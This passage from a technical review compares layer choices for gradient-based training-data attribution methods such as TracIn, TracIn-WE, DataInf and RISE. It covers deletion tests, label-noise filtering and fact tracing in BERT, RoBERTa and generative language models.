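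Vitel and Chhabra later found that the classification head is also poor at filtering out mislabeled examples, although its performance recovers when the method counts votes instead of adding up scores.

### Where the criticism doesn't apply

One argument for using the last layer is that it is sometimes the only layer trained. If a developer freezes a pretrained network and fits a new classification head, the other layers' weights don't change, so training examples have no influence through them. The last-layer gradient is then the whole gradient, and fitting the head is a convex problem. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold when only the last layer is fine-tuned. This argument doesn't apply to models in which every layer is trained, which include most language models.

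The other reply is that the evidence comes from classifiers. Yeh and colleagues didn't test text generation, and they list it as a second setting where their findings may not hold. Ran and colleagues likewise argue that results from fine-tuned classifiers aren't enough to decide the question for pretrained language models. The factorization supports this argument. With two classes, d contains only which label was correct and how wrong the model was. In a text generator, d has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, so two errors are similar only if the model missed similar tokens or wrongly expected similar ones. The final activations must also retain enough information to choose among tens of thousands of tokens.

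### Recent results on language models

Ran and colleagues built RISE, a last-layer method for text generators. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the output matrix has about 130 million entries, and its gradient is the same size. RISE therefore compresses a and d separately and stores about 130,000 numbers per text.

They compared it with RapidIn, which compresses the gradient of the full model, and with TrackStar, which also corrects for the optimizer and normalizes the gradients. The tasks were to find training texts with the planted phrase "howdy!", to separate finance from medicine, and to separate clean text from junk. The scores below are for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, and a score of 1 means a perfect ranking.

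| Task | RISE | RapidIn | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted phrase | 0.998 | 0.475 | 0.795 |
| Finance and medicine | 0.909 | 0.881 | 0.925 |
| Clean and junk text | 0.830 | 0.854 | 0.476 |

RISE has the best average, but its lead over RapidIn comes almost entirely from the planted-phrase task. On the other two tasks, the two methods average 0.870 and 0.868. A fixed phrase suits the output matrix because the error there records exactly which tokens the model got wrong. Even so, when Ran and colleagues hid the planted texts among a million web documents, only 5.9% of the top ten results were correct, compared with 3.0% for a standard keyword search.

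RISE also differs from plain last-layer TracIn. It scales the compressed a and d to length 1 at every token, so badly predicted tokens no longer count for more than well predicted ones. This removes the main fault in the toxicity results. It also adds a second score based on Wᵀd, the error after it has passed back through the output matrix, so that errors on words with similar meanings can match. In a small demonstration with a sentence about a cat sleeping on a blanket, the score based on d ranked advertisements for cat food and blankets above "Feline dozing on coverlet", while the score based on Wᵀd reversed that order. RISE's results show that the output layer has useful information for retrieval, but they don't show that the raw dot product works well.

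Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *On Support Samples of Next Word Prediction*, used the representer theorem to ask which training examples a language model's output matrix depends on. They trained a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 2.37 million next-token predictions from Wikipedia. The output matrix's row for token v is a weighted sum of the examples' final activations. Each example's weight is proportional to a coefficient, which is 1 − p(v) if v was the correct token and −p(v) if it wasn't, where p(v) is the probability the model gives v. They call an example a support sample if its coefficient has an absolute value of at least 0.9 for some token, and 54% of the examples were support samples.

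Some support samples pull the model toward a token and others push it away. The token "hens" had five of each kind. Subtracting the first kind from the output matrix raised the loss on "hens" from 0.24 to 16.73 and barely changed the loss on the data as a whole. Subtracting the second kind cut the loss on "hens" to zero but made the model worse overall.

They then tested whether these coefficients identify the examples necessary for training. They retrained after dropping a large part of the data, either at random or by keeping each example with a probability equal to its coefficient. The test loss with all the data was 5.08.

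| What they retrained | Kept by coefficient | Kept at random |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix only | 5.13 | 5.18 |
| Whole model | 5.69 | 5.47 |

The coefficients were slightly better than chance at choosing data for the output matrix and clearly worse than chance for the whole model. The pattern was the same in a 774-million-parameter model. This is the most direct evidence that a last-layer score can be accurate for the last layer but misleading for the rest of the network.

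Li, Du and colleagues also fitted a new output matrix to the activations of each of the 12 layers and counted the examples that were not support samples. The count was low in the shallower layers, jumped at the sixth, and grew rapidly toward the top. They conclude that these examples help form the model's internal representations. The count alone is weak evidence for this, because a support sample is roughly a token that the model predicts badly, and predictions improve with depth. The retraining results are better evidence that the layers below the output matrix learn from examples that get little weight in a last-layer score.

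## The case for the word embedding layer

Yeh and colleagues argue that the word embedding layer is the best single layer to use in a text classifier. The choice seems unlikely because the vector for "lazy" is the same in an insult as in a sentence about summer. They reason that the gradient for that vector still depends on the whole text, and that gradients cancel out less in this layer than in later ones.

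### Gradients that cancel out

Training often pushes a weight up on one example and down on another. Such a weight can have large gradients on thousands of examples and still finish close to where it started. TracIn counts those gradients in full, so the weight adds a large positive or negative amount to many scores, even though it contributed little to what the model learned. Yeh and colleagues call this the cancellation effect. They measure it for a set of weights W with the cancellation ratio:

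C(W) = Σₜ Σᵢ ηₜ ‖∇ℓ(Wₜ, zᵢ)‖ / Σₜ ‖Wₜ₊₁ − Wₜ‖

Here t runs over the saved checkpoints and i over the training examples. The numerator is the total size of the gradients on W, weighted by the learning rate. The denominator is the distance W moved from each checkpoint to the next.

Biases show most clearly how gradients from different examples can cancel. A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its output whatever the input is, so it can get a gradient from every example. Suppose a model scores comments for toxicity by adding up one weight per word and one bias, and training is about to start on 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic comments. The model gives both labels a probability of 0.5, so each comment's gradient on the bias is 0.5 or −0.5, depending on its label. The sizes of these gradients add up to 500, but the gradients themselves add up to zero, so a training step on all 1,000 comments leaves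 the bias unchanged.

Suppose a word occurs once in each of ten toxic comments and nowhere else. The ten gradients on its weight all have size 0.5 and the same sign, so both totals are 5. If the model takes one step on all the comments together, the cancellation ratio is 1 for the word and infinite for the bias. In a dot product with a toxic test comment that contains the word, the bias adds 0.25 or −0.25 to the score of each of the 1,000 comments, depending only on its label, while the word's weight adds 0.25 only to the scores of the ten comments that contain it.

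Yeh and colleagues expect the later layers of a network to behave more like the bias. In those layers, the model has reduced each text to features that many texts share, which the researchers call "shared logic", so almost every example has a gradient on the same weights. But in the embedding layer, a rare word's vector gets a gradient only from the texts that contain the word.

### The case deletion test

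A low cancellation ratio matters only if it comes with better attribution scores. To check this, Yeh and colleagues use the case deletion test, which comes from the study of linear regression. They rank the training examples by their influence on a test example x′, remove the top k proponents, retrain the model, and record the change in its confidence in the correct class y:

DEL₊(k) = E[p_y(x′) after removal − p_y(x′) before removal]

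E is the average over several retraining runs. Averaging DEL₊ over several values of k gives each method one score, which should be well below zero. Removing opponents instead gives a second score, DEL₋, which should be well above zero.

Koh and Liang had removed one example at a time. Removing a group is closer to how someone would use a ranking to repair a model. Averaging over retraining runs is necessary because retraining alone can change a prediction. When Yeh and colleagues retrained their toxicity model on unchanged data, 40 comments that it had misclassified by a modest margin were classified correctly 30% of the time.

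The test's main drawback is how much computation it needs. On the paper's largest data set, it took 19,800 fine-tuning runs of more than five hours each, or about 12 years of processor time. This helps explain why the paper used few test examples and compared few layers on transformers.

### Biases and layers in a news classifier

The most detailed comparison of layers used the small news classifier, which sorted articles from the AG News data set into four categories with 87% accuracy. Outside the embedding table, it had 21,222 parameters, of which 102 were biases. The biases had a cancellation ratio of 16,789, compared with 2,555 for the weights. The biases' gradients had a slightly larger total than the weights' (627,206 against 559,142), but the biases themselves moved only about a sixth as far (0.74 against 4.37). Dividing the gradient totals by the distances moved gives ratios about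 50 times larger than the printed ones for both groups, so one of the calculations must leave out a constant, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

Leaving the biases out of TracIn improved its deletion scores. The score for removing proponents went from −0.036 to −0.065, and the score for removing opponents went from 0.011 to 0.046. A group of parameters can therefore do a lot of harm to a dot product despite being less than half a percent of the total. Yeh and colleagues dropped biases from all their later calculations and compared the weights of each layer:

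| Layer | Cancellation ratio | Average cosine between examples | Proponents removed | Opponents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (embedding) | 1,863 | 0.035 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | 0.075 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | 0.21 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | 0.23 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | – | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The two early layers have lower ratios and better deletion scores than the two late ones. Removing the last layer's opponents lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer, when it should have raised it. The experiment supports dropping the late layers, but it gives only weak evidence for using the first layer, the word embeddings, alone. Using all the layers gave nearly the same result on opponents (0.046 against 0.045) and only a slightly weaker one on proponents. The second layer almost tied with the first on proponents.

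The cosines also don't fit the explanation well. Yeh and colleagues take the higher cosines in the late layers as evidence of shared logic. But if the gradients of different examples point the same way, they add up and move the weights far, which lowers the cancellation ratio. The late layers have higher ratios, so training must have pushed their weights back and forth. Shared features could cause this if examples of different classes pull on them in opposite directions, but an average cosine doesn't show whether they do.

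### A score built from shared words

Almost all of a text's gradient on the embedding table is zero, so applying TracIn to this layer takes less computation than the table's size suggests. The table has 23 million parameters in BERT-base, the larger of the two BERT models in these experiments.

The table's input at each position is a vector with a single 1 in it. For one position in each of two texts, the product (a · a′)(d · d′) from the rule for linear layers is therefore just d · d′ if the two tokens are the same, and 0 if they differ. Adding up all pairs of positions and grouping them by token gives

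score(x, x′) = Σ_w g_w(x) · g_w(x′), over tokens w that occur in both texts

where g_w(x) is the sum of the errors at every position where w occurs in x. Yeh and colleagues call this TracIn-WE, for "word embedding". Like ordinary TracIn, it adds up the scores from several checkpoints.

A text with 50 different tokens has a nonzero gradient on only 50 rows of the embedding table. In BERT-base, that is 38,400 numbers out of 23 million. Comparing two texts takes one short dot product for each token they share, and according to Yeh and colleagues, they typically share fewer than five. Influence functions lose this advantage because they need an inverse Hessian for the whole table.

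Long texts still take up a lot of storage, so a top-k version keeps only the k positions with the largest gradients in each text (k = 10 in all the experiments). This also stops an unimportant word from building up a large score just because it occurs many times.

The sum also shows which words produced a score. In one example, a training comment labeled non-toxic says that someone is "too lazy to fix tags" and later uses the phrase "end it". Two toxic test comments also contain both "lazy" and "end", but a different word contributes most of the score for each. The training comment's score for the first, about someone "too lazy to remember anything", is −9.2, of which "lazy" contributes −7.6 and "end" −0.3. Its score for the second, which mentions the "lazy days of summer" and then urges the reader to end their life, is −3.45, of which "end" contributes −3.12 and "lazy" only −0.25.

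### Context in the gradients

The last example suggests that TracIn-WE does more than count shared words. The vector for "lazy" is the same in all three comments, but its gradient is the error passed back to it through every later layer. That error depends on the surrounding words, how important the word was to the prediction, and the label.

Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with the word "not" in MNLI, a sentence-pair task whose labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. They wrote four pairs, each containing "not" once, and compared the gradient on "not" in one of them, the reference pair, with the gradient on "not" in the other three. The reference pair is "I think he is very annoying" and "I do not like him", which is an entailment.

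| Compared pair | Label | Dot product for "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "I think reading is very boring" / "I do not like to read" | Entailment | 0.34 |
| "I think reading is very boring" / "I do not hate burying myself in books" | Contradiction | −0.12 |
| A girl who "not only started playing the piano" early but also composed / She made music from long ago | Entailment | −0.05 |

The gradients on "not" were about equally long in all four pairs, so the differences in dot product come from their directions. The dot product is largest where "not" has the same role and the label is the same, negative where the label is the opposite, and close to zero where "not only" isn't a negation. Four invented pairs can't show how often this happens, and the best match also shares the phrase "I do not like" with the reference pair. But the example refutes the objection that because a word's embedding doesn't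 depend on context, its gradient can't depend on it either.

### Results with BERT and RoBERTa

The main experiments apply the case deletion test to transformers. For toxicity, Yeh and colleagues used the same small fine-tuned BERT model as in their last-layer analysis and 40 test comments, half of them toxic. For AG News, they fine-tuned the small BERT on 50,000 articles and used 100 test articles. In both tasks, they removed 10 to 100 examples at a time and retrained ten times for each setting. For MNLI, they fine-tuned the 110-million-parameter BERT-base on all 433,000 sentence pairs, tested 30 pairs, and removed 20 to 5,000 examples. They also repeated the toxicity test with RoBERTa.

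| Task and model | Removed | Last-layer TracIn | TracIn-WE | TracIn-WE, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, BERT | Proponents | −0.013 | −0.100 | −0.099 |
| | Opponents | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.151 |
| AG News, BERT | Proponents | −0.021 | −0.166 | −0.174 |
| | Opponents | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.131 |
| MNLI, BERT | Proponents | 0.006 | not tested | −0.198 |
| | Opponents | 0.026 | not tested | 0.169 |
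| Toxicity, RoBERTa | Proponents | 0.001 | −0.030 | −0.038 |
| | Opponents | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.030 |

The differences are large with BERT. On toxicity, removing the embedding layer's top proponents lowered the model's confidence nearly eight times as much as removing the last layer's, with standard deviations of only 0.003 to 0.004. On MNLI, removing 60 examples chosen by an embedding-based ranking had more effect than removing 5,000 chosen by the last layer's. Last-layer influence functions and representer points did about as badly as last-layer TracIn. TracIn-WE also beat the hybrid score that used TF-IDF word overlap in place of activation similarity, so its advantage doesn't come only from matching words.

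The rankings also helped correct mistakes. For the 40 misclassified comments, removing the 50 strongest opponents according to the top-10 version corrected the mistake 73% of the time. Using last-layer influence functions to choose the opponents corrected it 33% of the time, barely more than the 30% from retraining on unchanged data. Neither removal noticeably affected the model's overall accuracy.

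The RoBERTa result is much weaker. All the effects are small, with standard deviations of about 0.013 to 0.022. The top-10 version's lead over last-layer TracIn on proponents is about two standard deviations, while the leads on opponents are close to one. Last-layer influence functions scored 0.023 on opponents, which is within the noise of TracIn-WE's 0.033. The direction agrees with the BERT results, but this test would be weak evidence on its own.

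The small BERT model is also unusual. The checkpoint that Yeh and colleagues link to has only two blocks, with vectors of 128 numbers. By a rough count, its embedding table holds about 90% of its parameters, while a two-class head would have only 256 weights. Comparing the largest matrix in the model with the smallest is weak evidence about the layers in between. The MNLI result is more reassuring, because BERT-base has 12 blocks and only about a fifth of its parameters are in the embedding table.

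However, the MNLI test didn't include a middle layer either. The only transformer experiment that did was a check in an earlier round of the toxicity tests, where removing the second layer's top proponents gave −0.031, compared with −0.025 for the last layer and −0.105 for the embedding layer. This supports the embedding layer over one middle layer, in one task, with a two-block model. Overall, the results are strong evidence that the embedding layer beats the last layer in BERT classifiers, but they don't show whether it beats the middle layers.

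### Texts with few words in common

Because TracIn-WE adds up terms for shared tokens, it could miss a training text that makes the same point in different words. Yeh and colleagues reply that any two texts share the special tokens BERT adds at the start and end of every input, and that the gradients on these tokens reflect everything in between. For example, in one sentence pair, the inference is from a man being annoying to the speaker not liking him. In another, it is from a woman finding reading boring to her not loving it. The two pairs have no words in common, but their start and end tokens contribute 1.15 to the dot product. If the second pair is replaced with one about playing the piano, the contribution is −0.05.

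To test this on real data, Yeh and colleagues took each toxicity test comment and ranked only the 5,000 training comments that had the least word overlap with it. They also froze the embedding table during training. The scores below are for removing proponents and opponents from this restricted set.

| Score used | Proponents removed | Opponents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer TracIn | −0.006 | 0.010 |
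| TracIn-WE | −0.018 | 0.026 |
| TracIn-WE, start and end tokens only | −0.008 | 0.015 |
| TracIn-WE, without common tokens | 0.003 | 0.001 |

TracIn-WE still did best, though its effects were about a fifth as large as in the full toxicity test. Without common tokens, it failed completely. The start and end tokens alone gave about half the effect, so stop words and punctuation must also have helped. In the full test, where training comments could share any words with the test comment, using only the start and end tokens failed to find proponents. Removing the supposed proponents raised the model's confidence by 0.016 instead of lowering it. Most of TracIn-WE's success in the full test must therefore have come from other shared words.

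When Yeh and colleagues repeated the low-overlap test with embeddings trained in the usual way, every method failed. Removing proponents raised confidence slightly, and removing opponents lowered it. They suggest that examples without shared words may have little influence on each other in such a model. If two words start with similar vectors and the embedding table is frozen, what the model learns about one also applies to the other, but training the table can move the vectors apart. The influence may instead exist but be impossible for any of the methods to find, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

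Freezing the table also creates a problem for the cancellation argument. A frozen weight doesn't move, so its cancellation ratio is infinite, and no training example can influence the model by changing it. Yet the gradients on those weights gave the best ranking. In this experiment, at least, low cancellation can't explain that ranking, and embedding gradients must have worked as a measure of similarity between texts. Vitel and Chhabra also compute scores from an embedding table that they froze during fine-tuning.

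### What changes in a text generator

Yeh and colleagues exclude generative tasks from their claims. One mathematical obstacle to extending TracIn-WE to such tasks is tied embeddings, where the input and output share one table.

The input part of a tied table's gradient has nonzero rows only for tokens in the text. In the output part, each token's row is the final vector multiplied by the error in that token's predicted probability. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every row is nonzero, even for tokens that occur in neither text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and vectors of 2,000 numbers, a text with 300 different tokens has 600,000 nonzero entries in its input part and 100 million in its output part.

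The dot product changes too. Writing the two parts as I and O, it becomes

(I + O) · (I′ + O′) = I · I′ + I · O′ + O · I′ + O · O′

Only I · I′ is a sum over shared words. The term O · O′ is the last-layer score that TracIn-WE was supposed to replace, and it could easily be the largest of the four, because the output matrix often has the largest gradient of any layer. One solution is to compute the gradient with respect to the input vectors rather than the table, which keeps only I. The score is then sparse again, but it leaves out how training changes the table's weights through the output side. Classifiers don't have this problem because their head has one row per class rather than one per word.

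### Tracing facts to their sources

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) made the first independent comparison of layers. They fine-tuned mT5, a 580-million-parameter model that fills in blanks, on sentences from encyclopedia abstracts with a name or other key phrase missing. They then had it complete statements such as "Mishal Husain works for" and tried to find the training sentences that state the fact.

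Scoring every training sentence would have taken too long, so for each query Akyürek and colleagues ranked only all the true sources, 100 sentences that had high word overlap with the query, 100 with the same answer, and 100 chosen at random. A method scores 100 for a query if the highest-ranked true source comes first, 50 if it comes second, 33 if it comes third, and so on.

One study tried TracIn with various sets of layers, and the embedding layer alone did best, ahead of all the layers together. Each matrix's gradient was scaled to length 1 before comparison, so large gradients outweighing those of other layers can't explain the result. The paper also describes the model as having a separate output matrix, which avoids the complication of tied embeddings. This is the best evidence for using the embedding layer outside classification.

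However, the benchmark seems to reward word matching. BM25, a standard search method that scores texts by shared words without using the model, reached 77.55. TracIn's best score was 48.56 with checkpoints from fine-tuning and 62.38 with checkpoints from pretraining. The higher TracIn score is suspicious because the queries were about facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterward, so gradients from before the model learned a fact were better at finding its source than gradients from when it was learning it. When Akyürek and colleagues compared the model's internal representations instead of its gradients, the embedding layer's output again did best, which they attribute to lexical similarity. They argue that embedding gradients also include context, but the layer comparison doesn't show how much the context helped.

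A second benchmark uses invented facts, with several spellings of each name and two wordings of each relation, to make word matching less useful. TracIn ranked a true source first for every query, while BM25 scored 87.69. This shows that gradients can find more than repeated words. However, these results are for the best set of layers, and the comparison between layers comes from the benchmark of real facts.

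Embedding gradients could next be tested on texts that look like the query but don't contain the answer. Yu and colleagues taught a 4-billion-parameter model the outputs of made-up functions and added documents in the same format as the test question but about irrelevant functions. These distractors reduced the recall of TRAK, which uses all the layers, to nearly zero. BM25 still did well because the function names were distinctive. A score based on shared tokens might also benefit from the names, or it might be misled by the format, but none of the methods they compared used the embedding layer alone.

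### Embedding gradients in current generative models

Researchers have started to use embedding gradients on larger generative models without first checking whether these gradients are the best choice. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) investigated why a model outputs a particular confidence level, such as 90%, for an answer. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence level. They scored the texts in both sets by the cosine similarity between their embedding gradients and the gradient of the model's full response.

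In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the texts about the question won 0.78 comparisons for every one they lost, compared with 1.42 in the 7-billion-parameter version. Xia and colleagues conclude that the larger model may be imitating expressions of confidence. They cite the work on TracIn-WE for their choice of layer, but they didn't try another layer or retrain without the texts. They show that the method is practical at this scale but don't test its accuracy.

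Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, compared layers using AMD-OLMo-1B, a generative model with 1.2 billion parameters. They took 988 prompts and answers from its fine-tuning data and had another model paraphrase them. They checked whether each paraphrase's gradient was closer to the original's gradient than to the gradients of four similar examples. The embedding layer and the full gradient both succeeded 99.3% of the time, so the task was too easy to show a difference between them.

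In a harder version, Hinterleitner and colleagues paraphrased only the prompt and let the model write its own answer. The embedding layer's gradient identified the original 23.1% of the time and the full gradient 21.8%, while guessing would give 20%. The gate matrices, one of three kinds of matrix in this model's feed-forward blocks, averaged 25.6%. With 988 examples, a single result has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the embedding layer's lead over the full gradient could easily be chance. The task tests whether gradients can be used to match a reworded example to its original. They treat this as necessary for good attribution, but it doesn't measure what would happen if the example were missing from training.

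Hinterleitner and colleagues may not even have tested the input side. The 112 matrices in the model's blocks and one vocabulary-sized table account for all of its 1.2 billion parameters, so the model almost certainly has tied embeddings, meaning that the input embedding and the last layer share one matrix. Unless they separated the two parts, the gradient they measured for the embedding layer also contains the last layer's gradient.

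## The case for the middle layers

The studies that favored the last layer or the word embedding layer barely tested the blocks in between. Two later studies tested those blocks, and both recommend the middle layers. Vitel and Chhabra compared the embedding layer, the blocks and the classification head in four models, while Gu and colleagues searched for the best single block in two others. The two studies agree less in their detailed results, where the best blocks range from the first quarter of one model to the last quarter of another.

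### The label-noise filtering test

Vitel and Chhabra tested how well each layer's gradients identify mislabeled training examples. They used eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English benchmarks that covers sentiment, grammar, paraphrase and inference, and made each a choice between two labels. For each task, they took up to 4,500 training examples and flipped 20% of the labels.

They then fine-tuned a model on the noisy data for ten epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. At that checkpoint, they scored every training example against 500 validation examples and averaged each training example's scores. A mislabeled example should push the model toward wrong answers on similar validation examples, so its average score should be low. They removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest average scores, retrained from the starting point, and recorded the best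 accuracy on 500 test examples. They ran each setting with ten random seeds.

Vitel and Chhabra used RoBERTa-Large (355 million parameters, 24 blocks), Llama 3.2 1B (16 blocks), Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 blocks) and Mistral 7B (32 blocks). They divided each model's blocks into four equal groups and compared these with the classification head and the frozen embedding table. They trained LoRA matrices only on the query and value matrices, two of the four weight matrices in attention, so the results for the blocks cover attention but not the feed-forward parts.

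### TracIn, cosine and DataInf

The study used three scores. The first, its version of TracIn, is the plain gradient dot product at one checkpoint. The second is cosine similarity within each layer.

The third score is DataInf, an approximate influence function that Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, designed for models trained with LoRA. They give each layer its own Hessian and estimate it by averaging the matrix g gᵀ over all n training examples, where g is an example's gradient in that layer. They also add a small constant λ to the diagonal so that the matrix has an inverse. Inverting the average takes a lot of computation, but each example's own matrix has a simple inverse:

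(g gᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) (I − g gᵀ / (λ + ‖g‖²))

DataInf averages these inverses instead of inverting the average. The two are not equal. For example, the average of 1 and 4 is 2.5, whose inverse is 0.4, but the average of their inverses is 0.625. With the sign set so that positive means helpful, one layer's score is

(1/λ) [ g(z) · g(z′) − (1/n) Σᵢ (g(zᵢ) · g(z)) (g(zᵢ) · g(z′)) / (λ + ‖g(zᵢ)‖²) ]

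The bracketed term is the TracIn dot product minus a correction for directions common in the training data. Kwon and colleagues set λ in each layer to a tenth of the average squared gradient entry, so dividing by λ removes much of the advantage of layers with large gradients. In a layer with thousands of parameters, this λ is tiny compared with ‖g‖², which makes the correction mild. A direction that accounts for half of every gradient's squared length loses only half its weight, whereas the exact inverse would almost eliminate it.

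Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on DataInf's error that grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, which is why they recommend the method for small LoRA matrices. On RoBERTa-Large, DataInf's scores correlated better with the exact layer-by-layer influence function than plain dot products did, and the correlation generally fell as the LoRA matrices grew. DataInf also needs dot products between pairs of training examples. That was too much computation for the embedding table, so Vitel and Chhabra have no DataInf result for it.

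### Win rates by layer group

Vitel and Chhabra compared layer groups in pairs on the same task and seed, and counted how often each group led to the more accurate retrained model. Their conference slides give the same win rates as the paper:

| Model | Score | Embedding | 1st quarter | 2nd quarter | 3rd quarter | 4th quarter | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | DataInf | – | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
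| | TracIn | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| | Cosine | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | DataInf | – | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| | TracIn | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| | Cosine | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | DataInf | – | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| | TracIn | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
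| | Cosine | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | DataInf | – | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| | TracIn | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| | Cosine | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The average in each row is about 0.4, so a win rate of 0.5 is better than it looks.

The best layer depends on both the model and the score. Qwen is the only model whose best blocks are clearly in the middle, though DataInf does equally well there on the first three quarters. In Mistral and Llama, the best groups are the first and second quarters. In RoBERTa, DataInf and cosine do best on the later blocks, but TracIn does best on the embedding layer, as Yeh and colleagues would predict. When Vitel and Chhabra compared all combinations of score and layer on RoBERTa, DataInf on the last quarter won 70% of its comparisons, and TracIn on the embedding layer won 51%.

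They suggest that the best layers move from late to early as models get deeper. Their win rates don't support this, because Llama has the fewest blocks of the four models and its best groups are in the first half. RoBERTa is also the only one of the four that processes text in both directions, but one such model isn't enough to show whether this explains where the best layers are.

The evidence against the last layer is more consistent. The classification head is worst or tied for worst in 11 of the 12 rows, and the last quarter of the blocks does poorly in Llama and Mistral whichever score is used.

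The case against the embedding layer is weaker. The TracIn comparisons also included TracIn-WE, the embedding score that Yeh and colleagues recommend. Its top-10 version had a win rate of 0.56 on Llama, the highest for any TracIn score on that model, and 0.58 on Mistral, just below the 0.61 for the first quarter of layers.

### How much accuracy the choice of layer gained

Win rates don't show the size of a difference. These are the average accuracies over the eight tasks for Mistral:

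| Examples removed before retraining | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All mislabeled examples, plus clean ones to make up 30% | 81.9 |
| Lowest by DataInf, second quarter | 75.7 |
| Lowest by TracIn, first quarter | 75.2 |
| Lowest by TracIn-WE, top 10 | 75.1 |
| Random 30% | 73.6 |
| Lowest by TracIn, head | 70.2 |
| Lowest by TracIn, all layers | 70.2 |

The best group of blocks improved on random removal by about 2 points, a quarter of what perfect filtering would have gained. It beat the best embedding score by only 0.6 points, and by 0.1 points when both used TracIn. Using the head to choose which examples to remove was worse than choosing them at random.

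TracIn on all layers did no better than TracIn on the head alone. The two results are within about a point of each other on every task, and they are nearly the same on Llama too. This is probably because the head's gradients are so large that they determine the sum. The result is indirect evidence that one layer can dominate a raw dot product in a real model, although the layer here is a small classification head, not the output matrix of a text generator.

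On Llama, no combination of layer and score was clearly better than random removal. DataInf on the second quarter averaged 75.8%, compared with 76.3% for random removal and 82.2% for perfect filtering. In an appendix, Vitel and Chhabra beat random removal by using only the LoRA matrices on the value projections in blocks 8 and 9, and by letting each validation example vote instead of averaging the scores. But they chose those blocks because scores from them had identified the most flipped labels, and someone cleaning a real data set couldn't know which labels were flipped. With ordinary averaging, even these blocks did not beat random removal.

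### The noise detection rate

That choice is based on the noise detection rate, the share of mislabeled examples that fall within the lowest-scored 30%. Random removal has an expected rate of 30%, and a perfect ranking would reach 100%. Computing the rate doesn't require retraining, so Vitel and Chhabra propose it as a quick substitute for the full test.

Suppose a method has a noise detection rate of 60% on 4,500 examples, 900 of them mislabeled. It removes 540 mislabeled examples and 810 clean ones, which lowers the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 11%. But accuracy can still fall if the 810 clean examples are unusual ones that the model needed. This may be why the detection rate correlates only moderately with accuracy (0.4 to 0.7 with averaged scores, depending on the model and method).

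The detection rate for mislabeled examples also varied within each block. In all four models, it was highest for the B matrices on the value projections, and Vitel and Chhabra recommend using them. B is the nearer to the output of LoRA's two matrices, A and B. In the larger models, the rate for these B matrices peaked in the middle blocks. The choice of matrix within a block may therefore matter as much as the choice of block, but comparisons of whole layers don't show this.

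TracIn often put a large share of the mislabeled examples in the most helpful tenth of the training data as well as in the least helpful tenth, where they belong. This happened especially when it used the embedding layer or the head. DataInf did the same on some Mistral tasks. The likely cause is that the mislabeled examples have large gradients, as did the misclassified examples that Pruthi and colleagues removed from their lists.

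### Results on text generation

Vitel and Chhabra repeated the layer comparison on three text generation data sets that Kwon and colleagues introduced, one on grammar and two on mathematics. Each data set contains several categories of instruction, and a good score should rank training examples from the test example's category above the rest. They tested Qwen and Mistral and added newer methods, including one that compares the model's internal representations instead of its gradients.

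Early blocks did poorly in both models, and the last blocks were usually worse than those just before them. The best block varied with the model, data set and method, but was generally between 20 and 24. These blocks are near the start of the last quarter in Qwen. In Mistral, they are around the boundary between the third and fourth quarters, both of which had below-average win rates in the label-noise test.

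Vitel and Chhabra take this as confirmation of their main result. It supports the claim that the first layer isn't best, but it contradicts the label-noise results on which blocks are best. For Mistral, the best region was in the first half of the model in the label-noise results, but about two thirds of the way through in this test. The test also involved no retraining, so it shows which gradients separate categories of instruction, but not which examples the model's answers depended on.

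### A score for choosing one block

Gu and colleagues tested for stability. They wrote five versions of each target example that differed only in wording or layout. For instance, one version labeled the parts "Passage" and "Question", and another labeled them "Context" and "Query". A method that responds to content should select nearly the same training data for all five.

Their method, Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution, first fine-tunes the model briefly. It then computes the update that each version would cause in each block, which is the gradient after Adam's rescaling. The score for block l is

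Sₗ = μ̂ₗ − 0.7 σ̂ₗ

where μₗ is the average length of the updates and σₗ measures how much they vary between versions of the same example. The hats mean that each quantity is expressed in standard deviations above or below its average across blocks. The method picks the block with the highest score and ranks training examples by cosine similarity in that block alone.

The score increases with the size of a block's updates as well as their stability. If every block's updates varied by the same percentage when the wording changed, σₗ would be proportional to μₗ and the two standardized values would be equal. The score would then be 0.3 μ̂ₗ, so the block with the largest updates would score highest despite being no more stable than the others. Dividing σₗ by μₗ would measure relative stability directly. Update size is less of a problem here than in a raw dot product, because it affects only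 the choice of block, not the cosine similarities that rank the examples.

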